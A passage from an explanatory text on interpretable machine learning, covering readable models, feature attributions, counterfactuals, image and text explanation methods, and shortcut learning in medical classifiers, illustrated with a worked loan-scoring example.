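- if the person is a man aged 18 to 20, predict arrest;
- otherwise, if the person is 21 to 23 and has two or three prior offences, predict arrest;
- otherwise, if the person has more than three prior offences, predict arrest;
- otherwise, predict no arrest.

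On records from Broward County, Florida, this list had about the same error rates as COMPAS, a proprietary score with more than 130 inputs that American courts use. The algorithm that builds the list minimises the share of past cases the list gets wrong plus a penalty for each rule. With a penalty of 0.01, it adds a rule only if doing so corrects at least 1% of the cases, which keeps the list short.

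A decision tree tests one condition at a time, and each result leads to another test or to an output. The bank's tree might first test for late payments and then set a higher minimum income for people who have paid late. A reader can follow one applicant's path and see the exact thresholds. Trees can easily represent rules that apply only in combination, but they represent gradual trade-offs poorly. In the loan model, 2,000 euros of extra income always makes up for 1,000 euros of extra debt, and a tree could only approximate this with many thresholds.

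A generalized additive model, or GAM, replaces each weight of a linear score with a curve:

score = f₁(income) + f₂(debt) + f₃(late payments)

The algorithm learns each f from the data. The user reads it as a graph, with the feature along the bottom and its contribution up the side. The curve for income might climb until 60,000 euros and then go flat, which would mean that earning more than that no longer helps. The model still adds up the contributions. A GAM can also include terms for a few pairs of features, which the user reads as heatmaps. The explainable boosting machine, or EBM, is a modern GAM that usually includes such pairs, and recent comparisons often use it to represent readable models.

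How large a model can be before people can no longer read it depends on whether they want to understand the whole model or one case. A decision tree with ten levels of questions can have 1,024 leaves, more than anyone will read, but each case follows a path of only ten conditions. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana et al., 2015) recommends showing experts every term of a GAM in a familiar order if there are fewer than about 50, and sorting the terms by importance if there are more. One of the paper's models uses more than 4,000 terms to predict which patients will return to hospital within 30 days. When the researchers examined it one patient at a time, they found that usually fewer than 100 terms mattered for any one patient.

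Even with a sorted list, a reader can underrate the main reason for a prediction if it is split across several terms. The four largest terms for one of these patients were the numbers of inpatient visits ever, in the last 12 months, in the last six and in the last three. Each added only 0.21 to 0.31 to the risk score, but they all measure much the same thing, and together they added 1.1, enough to triple the odds of a return.

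### Asthma and pneumonia

The pneumonia model that gave a lower risk to patients with asthma has a longer history than its retellings usually include. In the mid-1990s, a project on the cost of health care tried several methods for predicting which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and treat the others as outpatients. Neural networks were the most accurate. On one dataset they reached an AUC of 0.86, against 0.77 for logistic regression, which is a linear score converted into a probability. (AUC is the probability that a model ranks a random patient who died above a random patient who survived. Guessing gives 0.5.)

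The researchers decided not to use the neural networks on patients after a less accurate method, which learned if-then rules, produced the rule that a history of asthma lowers the risk of dying from pneumonia. In *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care* (2017), Caruana, one of the researchers, recalls asking the doctors about the rule, and they thought the pattern was probably real. Hospitals usually sent asthmatic patients straight to intensive care, and people with asthma probably noticed trouble with their breathing sooner. The treatment worked so well that they died less often than other patients. No column in the data recorded how intensively the hospital had treated each patient, so the models linked the lower risk to asthma instead of the treatment.

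The neural networks had presumably learned the same pattern about asthma, and the researchers knew of ways to repair it. Caruana and colleagues explain that they rejected the networks because nobody could tell what else might need repair. If pregnant women had also received aggressive treatment, for example, a network might have recommended sending them home. The researchers chose logistic regression instead. It had learned the same pattern, but anyone could find the weight for asthma and change it.

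Two decades later, Caruana and colleagues fitted a GAM with pairs to one of the old datasets, which had 14,199 patients and 46 features. The model had 56 terms, one for each feature and ten for pairs of features. Its AUC was 0.857, compared with 0.846 for a random forest (a large collection of decision trees) and 0.843 for logistic regression. The graphs immediately showed lower risk for patients with asthma, and also for those with chronic lung disease or a history of chest pain. The rule learner had missed the last two patterns, which Caruana and colleagues suspect have the same cause as the asthma pattern.

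The graphs also show the size of each effect. A fever above 41.5 °C adds a point or more to the risk score. For a patient otherwise at the average risk of about 10%, one point raises the risk to about 23%. Some graphs show how the data were recorded rather than something about the patients. The heart-rate graph had an odd shape because 91% of patients had a recorded rate of 0 and no recorded rate was between 40 and 120. Apparently the hospitals had entered every normal heart rate as 0.

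Someone who sees the fault can fix it in several ways. Caruana and colleagues suggest setting the asthma term to zero or redrawing it. In *Interpretability, Then What?* (2022), a physician edited the same model so that asthma carried an average risk. This was a cautious change, since the true risk is arguably higher. *The Challenge of Crafting Intelligible Intelligence* (2018) discusses adding a feature for the treatment and retraining the model, which would probably show that asthma by itself raises the risk.

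Caruana warns that deleting the asthma column would not solve the problem, presumably because other features that go with asthma, such as wheezing, would carry the same pattern. Bin Tareaf, Al-Rajab and colleagues (2026) measured a similar effect in *Target leakage, not model class, explains reported accuracy in survey-based cardiovascular screening*. Their EBM, which screened survey respondents for past heart attacks, missed a larger share of cases in women than in men. Removing every term involving sex cut the gap from about 13 percentage points to about 4, but did not close it, because other features partly stood in for sex.

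Whether the asthma curve is a fault depends on how the model is used. Caruana points out that an insurer forecasting deaths under current care should keep it, because asthmatic patients do die less often. The curve is an accurate cue about the model and the data, and it is dangerous only for someone deciding whether to admit a patient.

Readable curves are also weaker evidence about the world than they seem. In *Navigating the Rashomon Effect*, Rosenberger, Schröppel and colleagues (2025) trained 92 versions of a GAM to predict demand for rental bicycles. Some left out features, and some allowed only curves that never change direction. The versions had comparable accuracy, but their curves differed noticeably. Each version's curves accurately show how that version makes its forecasts, so a manager can rely on them to understand a forecast, but not to learn how wind affects cyclists.

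### Dividing a score among the features

Now suppose the bank's model is opaque. A feature attribution gives each feature a number for its share, usually of the gap between the model's output and a baseline. Let the baseline be the average applicant, who earns 50, owes 10, has 0.5 late payments and scores 1.1. Our applicant scored −0.3, so the gap is −1.4. To divide it among the features, we change the average applicant's values to hers one at a time and record how the score changes.

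| Feature | Average applicant | Our applicant | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 50 | 40 | 0.05 × (−10) = −0.5 |
| Debt | 10 | 15 | −0.10 × 5 = −0.5 |
| Late payments | 0.5 | 1 | −0.8 × 0.5 = −0.4 |
| Score | 1.1 | −0.3 | −1.4 |

Income added 2.0 to her score in the first explanation of this refusal, but here it subtracts 0.5. Both are correct, but the first compares her with someone who has no income, no debt and no late payments, and the second compares her with the average applicant. The baseline serves as the foil in a contrastive question. Using either of the two approved applicants she knows as the baseline would attribute the whole gap to one feature. An attribution is therefore hard to interpret if it doesn't state its baseline.

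In a linear model, it makes no difference which feature we change first. In most other models it does. Shapley values deal with this by averaging over every possible order. They come from game theory, where Lloyd Shapley proposed them in 1953 as a way to divide a group's winnings among its members. For a model with n features, the contribution of feature i is

φᵢ = Σ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! × [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)]

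The sum runs over every set S of the other features. The term v(S) is the model's output when the features in S have the applicant's values and the rest have the baseline's. The bracket is the change in output when feature i joins S. The fraction is the share of all orderings of the features in which exactly the features in S come before i.

Shapley proved that only this rule meets four conditions: the contributions add up to the gap; two features that always make the same difference get the same contribution; a feature that never makes a difference gets zero; and if a model is the sum of two others, its contributions are the sums of theirs.

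The amount of computation grows quickly with the number of features. Three features have eight possible sets, and 30 have over a billion. SHAP, the method and software that made Shapley values popular in machine learning, either samples some of the sets or, for models built from trees, uses their structure to compute exact values faster. Choosing a baseline is also difficult. An average applicant might have half a late payment, which is impossible for a real person, so users of the method often average over many real applicants instead. But this can combine one person's income with another's debt in ways that no real person would have, and the model's output for those combinations may be meaningless.

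LIME, which Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin introduced in *Why Should I Trust You?*, takes a different route. It fits a simple model to the opaque one near a single case:

1. Make many variations of the applicant, such as one who earns 38 or one who owes 17.
2. Run the opaque model on each variation and record the score.
3. Give the variations that are closest to the applicant the most weight.
4. Fit a linear model with only a few features to the weighted results, and report its weights.

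Applied to the loan model, LIME would return the weights 0.05, −0.10 and −0.8 if it kept all three features. Each weight is the rate at which the model's output changes with that feature, so a user who mistakes the −0.10 for debt's share in the refusal will conclude that debt hardly mattered.

### When two features act together

Suppose the bank adds a penalty of 1.0 only for people who owe more than 10 and have also paid late.

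| Debt over 10 | Paid late | Penalty |
|---|---|---|
| No | No | 0 |
| Yes | No | 0 |
| No | Yes | 0 |
| Yes | Yes | −1.0 |

The baseline is an applicant with neither condition. If we add the high debt first, the score doesn't change, and adding the late payment then lowers it by 1.0. In the other order, the late payment changes nothing and the debt lowers the score by 1.0. Averaging the two orders gives −0.5 for each condition. This division is fair, since the two conditions are equally responsible for the penalty. But a person who reads "high debt: −0.5" will probably think that removing the debt would recover half the penalty, when removing either condition would recover all of it.

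This can change what an applicant decides to do. With the penalty, our applicant's score falls to −1.3. Her Shapley values, relative to someone who earns 50, owes 10 and has never paid late, are −0.5 for income, −1.0 for debt and −1.3 for the late payment. If she removes the −1.0 for debt from her score, she gets −0.3 and expects another refusal. But if she pays her debt down to 10, she scores 0.2 and gets the loan.

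LIME has trouble with the same penalty, because its answer depends on how widely the variations are spread. If they all have debts between 14 and 16 and one late payment, they all incur the penalty, and LIME gives debt a weight of −0.10. If their debts are 5, 10, 15, 20 and 25 and they count equally, the best straight line gives debt a weight of −0.16. Neither weight shows that the score drops by a full point when debt passes 10.

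Averaging over many applicants can also hide the interaction between debt and late payments. A partial dependence plot sets one feature to the same value for every applicant, averages the model's outputs, and repeats this for each possible value. If half of all applicants have paid late, the plot for debt drops by an extra 0.5 just above 10, which is the average of a 1.0 drop for the late payers and no drop for everyone else. Drawing a separate line for each applicant would reveal the two groups. A GAM with a joint term for debt and late payments would show the penalty directly, as a heatmap with one dark corner.

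### Counterfactuals

A counterfactual states a change to the input that would have changed the output. Under the original model, the refused applicant would have got her loan with a debt of 12, an income of 46 or a clean record. To find counterfactuals for an opaque model, a program tries altered inputs and looks for the smallest change that reverses the decision. This requires a measure of the size of a change, and no measure is neutral. The choice of measure determines whether 3,000 euros less debt counts as a smaller change than 6,000 euros more income. Combined changes also work, since an income of 43 and a debt of 13.5 bring the applicant's score to exactly 0.

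Anyone with access to the model can check a counterfactual by running the model once, which is a considerable advantage over attributions. Counterfactuals also handle the joint penalty. When it applies, the applicant would need a debt of 10, an income of 66 or no late payment, and each of these statements is true without qualification.

Counterfactual explanations leave out most of what the model does. From "a debt of 12", the applicant can't tell how much her income counted, or that the bank would lend to a higher earner with the same record. The statement also holds only if everything else stays the same. If she sells the van she works with to pay off 3,000 euros of debt, and her income falls to 34, her score is −0.3 again. It may not hold next year either, because the bank may have refitted its model. Rudin objects that the smallest change differs from person to person and depends on circumstances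 outside the database. A program can't determine whether this applicant would find it easier to earn more or to owe less.

### Should the bank use an opaque model at all?

Rudin argues that high-stakes decisions generally shouldn't rely on a black box explained by a separate model, because the explanation must be wrong somewhere. If a simple stand-in model agrees with the black box for 90% of people, it is wrong about one person in ten, and nobody knows which one. Even perfect agreement would not show that the two models use the same features. She gives the example of the news organisation ProPublica, which fitted a linear model that included race to the COMPAS scores and concluded that COMPAS depended on race. But race is correlated with age and criminal history, so a model can reproduce many of the scores from race even if COMPAS doesn't use it.

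It is also hard to combine a black box's output with outside knowledge. COMPAS does not account for the seriousness of the current crime, and a judge who doesn't know this may assume that it does. Complicated inputs also lead to mistakes. If a form has 130 entries and each has a 1% chance of being wrong, about 73% of forms would contain at least one error.

Finally, Rudin argues that the bank usually wouldn't lose accuracy by switching, at least when the features are meaningful. She notes that a well-known chart of the trade-off between accuracy and interpretability, from the American defence research agency DARPA, has no data behind it and no numbers on its axes. In her own work on predicting failures in New York's electrical grid, the algorithms' performance differed by at most 1% on a fixed dataset. Larger gains came from reading the models to find and correct faults in the data.

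One can reply that Rudin's point about separate explanations being wrong somewhere applies mainly to surrogate models that copy the whole model. A counterfactual doesn't copy the model, and it can be exactly true. Her other objection, that explanations leave out too much, still applies to counterfactuals.

Marques-Silva and Ignatiev (2023), in *No silver bullet*, question the claim that readable models explain themselves. They look for the smallest set of features that guarantees the output, whatever the values of the others, and show that the reasons people read off decision trees and rule lists often include unnecessary features. Rudin's rule list can illustrate the point. A man of 19 with five prior offences meets the first rule, so the apparent reason for the prediction is that he is young and male. But anyone with more than three prior offences gets the same prediction, so his age and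 sex made no difference.

The loan formula has the same weakness. A person who earns 20, owes 15 and has paid late twice scores −2.1. The late payments lowered her score by 1.6, more than the debt did, but she would have scored −0.5 even with a perfect record. Marques-Silva and Ignatiev conclude that even readable models need a program to explain them. They also find that programs can compute exact reasons efficiently for trees and rule lists, and they count this in favour of such models over black boxes.

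### The accuracy gap in 2025 and 2026

The most serious challenge to Rudin comes from tabular foundation models, which are large neural networks that developers train in advance on many tables, often artificial ones. Such a model takes the bank's past loans and a new application together as input and predicts the outcome, without any fitting to the bank's data. *TabPFN Through The Looking Glass* (2026) describes the understanding of how these models reach their predictions as still very limited.

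TabArena, a public benchmark that researchers keep updating, shows how fast foundation models have improved. In *TabArena* (2025), conventional neural networks and boosted trees, which add up many small decision trees, led the rankings. By November 2026, foundation models led. *TabAbax* (2026), a report on one of them, lists ratings for 99 methods and variants on 51 datasets. The ratings use the Elo system from chess, in which a 400-point lead means winning about ten times out of eleven.

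| Method | Elo rating |
|---|---|
| Kumo-Tabular, the leading foundation model | 1,957 |
| CatBoost, a boosted-tree method | 1,400 |
| EBM | 1,254 |
| Linear model | 988 |

By the usual Elo formula, the leader would beat the EBM on about 98 datasets in 100, CatBoost would beat the EBM on about 70, and the EBM would beat the linear model on about 82. The gap at the top is much wider in late 2026 than it was when Rudin wrote. But Elo counts wins and ignores margins, so a method that is slightly better on every table gets the same rating as one that is far better.

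Bin Tareaf and colleagues found that an interpretable model, the explainable boosting machine (EBM), performed almost as well as the best model they tested. They compared ten kinds of model on 442,067 answers to an American health survey, using each to identify people who had had a heart attack. The EBM reached an AUC of 0.8430. The best model, a foundation model called TabICL, reached 0.8440 but took 1,154 seconds to score 88,413 people, against 0.1 seconds for the EBM. Two of the features, an earlier diagnosis of heart disease and a chest scan, tend to follow from heart trouble and so are useless for screening. Removing them lowered every model's AUC by about 0.05, some fifty times the difference between the EBM and TabICL. This agrees with Rudin's experience that the choice of data can matter more than the choice of algorithm. However, this is only one dataset, and survey answers may contain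 little that a more complex model could use.

The gap should be larger where many features act together, because GAMs lose accuracy on such data (*Enhancing AI Interpretability with Localised Architectures*, 2026). If the bank's penalty applied only to people who owe a lot, have paid late and earn little, a GAM limited to single features and pairs could not represent it exactly. In insurance, though, *An Interpretable Deep Learning Model for General Insurance Pricing* (Laub, Pho and Wong, 2025) presents an additive model, with a small neural network for each feature and each chosen pair, that outperformed the other methods they tried in most cases.

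Choosing among readable models also takes some testing. Billa, Orlandi and colleagues (2026) compared sixteen of them on 216 datasets in *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope*. EBMs and symbolic regression, which searches for a formula that fits the data, did best at predicting quantities. For yes-or-no outcomes such as default, there was no stable ranking, and a dataset's characteristics did not help predict which method would do best. Methods that most strongly favored small models took much longer to train.

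Some researchers are trying to make the foundation models themselves easier to inspect. *Interpretable Tabular Foundation Models via In-Context Kernel Regression* (2026) replaces the last stage of such a model so that each prediction is a weighted average of past outcomes, and the user can see the weight of every past case. On 55 datasets, the modified model's accuracy was within 0.2% of the original's. A loan officer could see which former borrowers most influenced a refusal, but not why the model treated them as similar to the applicant, because the part that computes similarity remains opaque.

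Rudin proposes that nobody should deploy a black box for certain high-stakes decisions if an equally accurate readable model exists. Her weaker proposal would require anyone who introduces a black box to report how accurate the readable alternatives are. This seems easier to defend now because it doesn't assume how the comparison will turn out. It also matches the advice in *General Pitfalls of Model-Agnostic Interpretation Methods for Machine Learning Models* (2020) to start with simple models, move to GAMs, and measure the gain from each step towards complexity. A bank that finds a gain of 0.001 has little reason to give up a model its staff can read. If the gain is large, the bank has to weigh avoiding bad loans and accepting more good applicants against faults in the black box that it might never see.

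### Whether users understand the features

All of these cues refer to features, so they are of little use to someone who doesn't know what the features mean. Rossberg, Kleinberg and colleagues (2025), in *The Feature Understandability Scale for Human-Centred Explainable AI*, give the example of a bank refusing an applicant because her "income" and "character" were too low. She knows what income is, but "character" could mean many things.

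Two short questionnaires measure how well people understand a model's features, one for numerical features and one for categorical features. They were refined and tested with 1,440 participants. The questions cover whether people understand what a feature is and how it is measured, and whether they can see why a model would use it. One draft item was "I require no support to understand the feature". The questionnaires are meant to be given to the intended users before training, so that the developer can favour features those users understand.

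The questionnaires measure how well people think they understand a feature, and people may be wrong. An applicant would probably be confident about "debt" even if the bank's column recorded the share of her credit limit she had used. Asking people to say in their own words what would raise or lower the value might catch this. Leaving out a confusing feature may reduce accuracy, but not always. Some of the 92 bicycle models used only three of the five available features and still performed comparably.

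### Which cue answers which question

| Question | Cue | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Did the bank have the right facts about me? | The list of features and the values entered | A column's name may not match what it records |
| How does the model treat people in general? | The formula, rules or curves of a transparent model | Users may take an effect in the model for an effect in the world |
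| How does an opaque model respond to one feature? | A partial dependence plot | The average can hide groups that the feature affects differently |
| Why did I score lower than the average applicant, or than my neighbour? | An attribution with that person as the baseline | It splits the effect of features that act together |
| What would have got me the loan? | A counterfactual | The change may be impossible, or may alter other features |
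| Which of my details were enough to settle it? | The smallest set of features that guarantees the output | It doesn't show how close the decision was |

The refused applicant is likely to ask several of these questions at once, and the bank could answer them in a short letter. The letter could list the values the bank entered, explain that she scored 1.4 below the average applicant and how much each feature contributed to that gap, and add that she would have got the loan with a debt of 12. If the bank used the joint penalty, the letter should also state that rule in words, because she could not work it out from the attribution.

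## Cues for images and for text classifiers

A list of contributions works for the loan model because its features have names. For a 224-by-224-pixel photograph, the list would have 50,176 entries and mean nothing to anyone. Each pixel is only a color, and it would show something else if the photographer had stood a step to the left. Words have meanings of their own, but the words around them can weaken or reverse those meanings.

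Cues for images and text are usually shown on the data itself, as a heatmap over a picture or highlighted words in a review. *MELODY* (Chan, Nonato and colleagues, 2020) summarizes many local explanations at once and uses a different unit for each kind of data. For tables, the unit is a range of values, such as "precipitation of at least 90%". For images, it is a group of patches that look alike, such as pigs' noses. For text, it is a topic, because two reviews can make the same point in different words, such as "excellent" and "fantastic".

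### Covering part of an image

The most direct way to find out which part of an image matters is to cover a part and run the model again, a method called occlusion. In *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, Zeiler and Fergus (2013) slid a grey square across photographs and recorded the classifier's output at each position to test whether the network recognized the object or only its usual surroundings. In a photograph of a Pomeranian, the probability of the correct label fell sharply when the square covered the dog's face. The most probable label became "tennis ball", as a ball was still visible.

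Suppose a classifier gives a photograph a 0.90 probability of showing a cat. We divide the photograph into four patches, as *Unsupervised discovery of Interpretable Visual Concepts* (2023) does, and cover each in turn.

| Covered patch | Probability of "cat" | Drop from 0.90 |
|---|---|---|
| Top left | 0.40 | 0.50 |
| Top right | 0.70 | 0.20 |
| Bottom left | 0.85 | 0.05 |
| Bottom right | 0.88 | 0.02 |

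The top left patch matters most, so a heatmap would usually give it the strongest colour. The drops add up to 0.77 rather than 0.90 because occlusion does not divide the output among the parts, as Shapley values do. Colouring conventions also differ. *Analysis and Optimization of Convolutional Neural Network Architectures* (2017) describes a version in which each region's colour shows the result after covering it, so the most important region has the lowest value. A reader who expects high values to mark importance would read that map backwards.

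Occlusion needs no access to a model's structure, weights or gradients, as *Visualizing and Understanding Contrastive Learning* (2022) points out. Anyone who can submit images and read the scores can use it, including an outside auditor. However, it can take many runs of the model. The example took five, but moving a 16-pixel square in steps of its own width over a 224-by-224-pixel photograph would take 197.

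Such a map doesn't show which properties of a region affected the output, though people often describe it as showing "where the model looked". If the top left patch contains the cat's head, the output may have depended on the ears, the whiskers, the texture of the fur or a collar. Smaller patches could separate the collar from the ears, but they can't separate two properties that occupy the same place. *Zero-Shot Textual Explanations via Translating Decision-Critical Features* (2025) gives the example of "cat body" and "striped pattern", where a mask that hides one also hides most of the other.

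A small drop in the classifier's confidence when a patch is covered doesn't prove that the patch is irrelevant. Suppose a photograph shows a car's four tyres, each in a different patch, and the classifier needs to find only one tyre to be confident. Covering any single patch would hardly change the output, even if the classifier relied entirely on tyres. Covering all four tyres at once would reveal this, but only someone who already suspected tyres would try it.

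### Gradient maps and Grad-CAM

A gradient is the rate at which a model's output changes when its input changes slightly. The loan model's gradients are its three weights, and they are the same for every applicant. A neural network's gradients differ from image to image. Simonyan and colleagues proposed in 2013 to approximate the score for a class near one particular image by a linear function,

S(I) ≈ w · I + b

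where I is the list of pixel values and w is the list of gradients. The map colours each pixel by its gradient. It takes one calculation backwards through the network instead of hundreds of runs, but it requires the weights, so an auditor would need the owner's cooperation. It also answers a different question from occlusion. A gradient, like LIME's weight of −0.10 for debt, shows what a slight change would do, and not what would happen if the cat's head disappeared.

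Such maps show fine detail but often depend very little on the class. In a photograph with a cat and a dog, Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, found that the maps for the two animals were nearly identical. Their own method works on convolutional networks, which apply small pattern detectors at every position in an image. Each detector in the last convolutional layer produces a feature map, a coarse grid of numbers for how strongly its pattern appears in each place. Grad-CAM then takes four steps:

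1. Choose a class, and calculate the gradient of its score with respect to every number in every feature map.
2. Average the gradients over each feature map to get that map's weight.
3. Multiply each feature map by its weight and add up the results.
4. Replace negative values with zero and stretch the grid over the image.

In symbols, with Aₖ for the feature maps and αₖ for their weights, the heatmap is max(0, Σ αₖAₖ).

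To see what the last step discards, suppose there are two feature maps on a grid of four cells, one for whiskers and one for floppy ears, with weights for "cat" of 0.5 and −0.4.

| Cell | Whiskers | Floppy ears | Weighted sum | Heatmap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top left | 4 | 0 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| Top right | 1 | 2 | −0.3 | 0 |
| Bottom left | 0 | 3 | −1.2 | 0 |
| Bottom right | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The dog's ears in the bottom left lowered the score for "cat", but the heatmap gives them the same colour as the empty corner. Selvaraju and colleagues offer a second map that reverses the sign of the gradients to highlight regions whose removal would make the network more confident of the class.

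Grad-CAM needs access to the network's internal activity and gradients. It is typically about ten times faster than occlusion, but its maps are coarse. In two of the networks tested, the map was a 14-by-14 grid, so each cell covered about 16 by 16 pixels of a 224-by-224 image. The two methods also agree only weakly. Over 2,510 images, the rank correlation between Grad-CAM and occlusion maps was 0.254, where 1 would mean that they ranked all regions in the same order. A finer gradient method had a lower correlation with occlusion, 0.168, but a user who switched between Grad-CAM and occlusion would still often see a different region ranked highest.

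The map depends on which output the user asks about. Selvaraju and colleagues applied the method to a model that answers questions about pictures, and asked for the colour of a fire hydrant. For the answer "red" the map highlighted the red lower part, for "yellow" the yellow cap, and for "yellow and red" the whole hydrant. Comparing two such maps gives a partial contrastive explanation. But a map can look convincing even for an answer to which the model gives almost no probability. In another test, they added imperceptible noise to a photograph of a cat and a dog. The network then gave "airliner" a probability above 99.99% and "tiger cat" a probability of about 6.5 × 10⁻¹⁷, yet the map for "tiger cat" still highlighted the cat. They present this as a sign that the method is robust, but it is also a reason for users to check the probability whenever they read a heatmap.

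### Prototypes and named concepts

Some image classifiers show users what the model found as well as where. A part-prototype model learns a set of typical parts from its training images, such as a red crest or a webbed foot. For a new image, it measures how similar each patch is to each learnt part, and a simple final stage uses a weighted sum of the highest similarities to choose a class. For example, if the highest similarity is 0.9 for the crest and 0.2 for the foot, and their weights for "cardinal" are 5 and −2, the score for "cardinal" is 4.5 − 0.4 = 4.1. The user sees the crest in the photograph next to the crest from a training image, along with the calculation of the score.

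The developer has to build and train the model to give this cue, so nobody can add it to a finished black box without changing the model. Because the explanation is then part of the calculation, Nauta and Seifert (2023), in *The Co-12 Recipe for Evaluating Interpretable Part-Prototype Image Classifiers*, regard the reasoning from parts to class as faithful by design. They make an exception for the picture of each prototype, because the model stores the prototype as a list of numbers and a separate step has to find an image patch to represent it.

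The network that measures similarity remains opaque, and its similarity scores can differ from a person's judgment. Nauta and Seifert describe experiments on ProtoPNet, an early model of this type. When researchers compressed the images or added noise that people could not see, the similarity scores fell drastically. Training on disturbed images helped but lowered accuracy somewhat. When other researchers cropped or rotated the images, ProtoPNet matched them to different prototypes, some from other classes, while ProtoTree, which arranges its prototypes in a decision tree, still matched them to the same ones.

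"This part looks like that one" also leaves open how the two parts are alike. A yellow throat might match because of its colour or its shape. Showing several matching patches for each prototype narrows this down. The summaries by Chan and colleagues do something similar for an ordinary network that sorts birds into 200 species. One group of patches shows that the network recognizes yellowthroats by yellowish areas on the upper body. The summaries also help explain a mistake with another species, whose beak and neck resembled features the network had learnt from blue-winged warblers.

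A concept cue starts from a word that people have chosen. Suppose a developer wants to know whether a network uses stripes to recognize zebras. She can use testing with concept activation vectors, a method Been Kim and colleagues published in 2018. She collects pictures of striped things and a set of random pictures, and records the activity of one internal layer for each picture. She then fits a linear classifier that separates the two sets, and the direction from the random set toward the striped set represents "stripes" inside the network. Finally, she calculates for each zebra photograph whether a small step in that direction would raise the zebra score. If it would for 90 photographs out of 100, the score is generally sensitive to stripes.

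Testing with concept activation vectors (TCAV) needs the same access to the model as Grad-CAM, plus example pictures of each concept. It gives a global cue in ordinary words, which a heatmap cannot provide, but it covers only the concepts somebody thought to test. If most of the striped example pictures are also black and white, the direction meant to represent stripes may represent black and white instead.

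*Zero-Shot Textual Explanations via Translating Decision-Critical Features* starts from the classifier's decision, finds the internal features that mattered to it, and describes them with entries from a bank of concepts. Nobody has to guess which concept to test, but the bank has to exist beforehand, and the explanations become less reliable if it doesn't suit the images. The paper warns that a description can suit the image without reflecting the evidence the classifier used, and that there are no widely accepted tests for detecting this.

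### A shortcut in chest X-rays

The side markers in Kaur and colleagues' radiologist example are only one of the shortcuts that COVID-19 models have used in chest X-rays. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, applied explanation methods to models that seemed accurate but failed at new hospitals, and found that they relied on confounding factors instead of signs of disease. These factors included side markers, other annotations and image borders, according to *Image Embeddings Extracted from CNNs Outperform Other Transfer Learning Approaches*. DeGrave and colleagues blame the way developers gathered the training images, which was almost ideal for teaching shortcuts. If the COVID-19 images come mostly from one set of hospitals and the other images mostly from another, anything that distinguishes the hospitals also predicts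 the diagnosis.

*Explanatory Interactive Machine Learning* describes a patient's X-ray for which a Grad-CAM map reveals that the letter "R" in the upper corner strongly influenced the COVID-19 prediction. The paper suggests several reasons why the letter might be associated with the disease. Newer machines may add it more often, or hospitals in a badly affected region may use machines that add it automatically. Patients with COVID-19 also often lie face down, which changes where it is practical to put the marker.

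The heatmap cannot show which of these reasons is correct, because it describes the model and not the hospitals. But even a heatmap for a single image is good evidence that the model does not use only the lungs. A test on more X-rays from the same sources would have missed the problem, because the letter would have predicted the diagnosis in those images too.

The map also doesn't show how much of the model's accuracy depends on the marker, since a model can use markers and lungs together. *Multi-centre benchmarking of deep learning models for COVID-19 detection in chest x-rays* found that its maps consistently highlighted the lower lungs and the edges of the heart. Some also highlighted monitor wires, breathing tubes and annotations, which the study describes only as "possibly" representing shortcuts. A breathing tube is a sign that a patient is very ill, but it is useless for detecting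 the disease early.

A heatmap that highlights only the lungs would not show that a model relies on disease, either. The model might depend on a shade of grey peculiar to one hospital's machine, which is present in the lungs as it is everywhere else. DeGrave and colleagues warn that even testing on outside data is not enough to show that a model relies on disease, because the same shortcut may work at the new hospital. *Impact of Lung Segmentation on the Diagnosis and Explanation of COVID-19* reports that they used generative networks, which can produce altered versions of an image, as well as heatmaps.

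Changing the suspected cause provides stronger evidence. Selvaraju and colleagues trained a network to tell doctors from nurses on 250 images of each from a search engine. It did well on other images from the same source but got only 82% right in a later test. The heatmaps highlighted faces and hairstyles, so the researchers checked the training images and found that 78% of the doctors were men and 93% of the nurses were women. They added female doctors and male nurses, kept the number of images the same and trained the network again. It got 90% right on a more balanced test set, as one would expect if the first network had been relying on gender.

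Heatmaps can reveal a model's flaws only if someone looks at the right ones. Samek and Müller (2019), in *Towards Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, describe a classifier that won a well-known competition and recognized horses partly by a copyright watermark that appeared on many of the horse pictures. The organizers and participants had overlooked the watermarks for years. Researchers later grouped the heatmaps for horse pictures by similarity and found four strategies: one relied on the horse and rider, one on hurdles and other riding equipment, and two on the watermark, one in portrait pictures and one in landscape pictures. Grouping combines many local cues into a rough global one, so a person can check four patterns instead of thousands of heatmaps.

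Reviews from 2026 suggest that medical research still relies heavily on separate methods that explain models after training. Rahman, Calhoun and Plis (2026), in *Deep learning interpretability in neuroimaging*, selected about 409 brain studies that applied explanation methods. They write that researchers often choose a method without considering its known weaknesses, and that most methods were developed for ordinary photographs. They also warn that models with built-in explanations still need checking afterwards.

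Borra, Dey and colleagues (2026), in *Explainability and Trust in Deep Learning for Cancer Imaging*, ask whether a model's reasoning has the same structure as a clinician's. A heatmap alone cannot establish this, because it marks one area, while a clinician weighs a lesion's edge, its surroundings and the patient's history. They also report a study of 5,478 prostate scans from 13 European centres. Differences in scanner manufacturer and in the use of one type of coil lowered the AUC by 0.05 on average when researchers tested a model on scans unlike those in its training data. A heatmap centred on the prostate would look equally reassuring whether or not the model had adapted to one manufacturer's images.

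### Words and passages

Occlusion works for text too. One removes a word, runs the classifier again and highlights the word according to the change in the score. Gradients, LIME and Shapley values can also determine the highlighting. Highlighting is easy to read, but it gives each word a single number, which can't show how words affect each other. For example, if a classifier gives film reviews positive scores for praise and negative scores for complaints, the effect of "bad" in "not a bad film" depends on "not".

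| Text | Score |
|---|---|
| a film | 0 |
| not a film | −0.5 |
| a bad film | −2.0 |
| not a bad film | 1.0 |

Removing "not" from the last phrase lowers the score by 3.0, and removing "bad" lowers it by 1.5, so the highlighting would mark both words as positive. Shapley values, with "a film" as the baseline, give 1.25 to "not" and −0.25 to "bad". These add up to the correct total, but a reader might conclude from them that "not" is a positive word in general and that "bad" hardly matters.

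Separate scores for "not" and "bad" cannot describe this classifier. Alone, "not" scores −0.5 and "bad" scores −2.0, for a total of −2.5. The remaining 3.5 comes from the effect of "not" on "bad". The loan model's joint penalty for high debt and late payment raised the same problem, but a bank could at least state that rule, whereas such combinations are very common in language. Better cues are a score for the phrase "not bad" as a unit, or a counterfactual stating that the review would have been classified as negative without "not".

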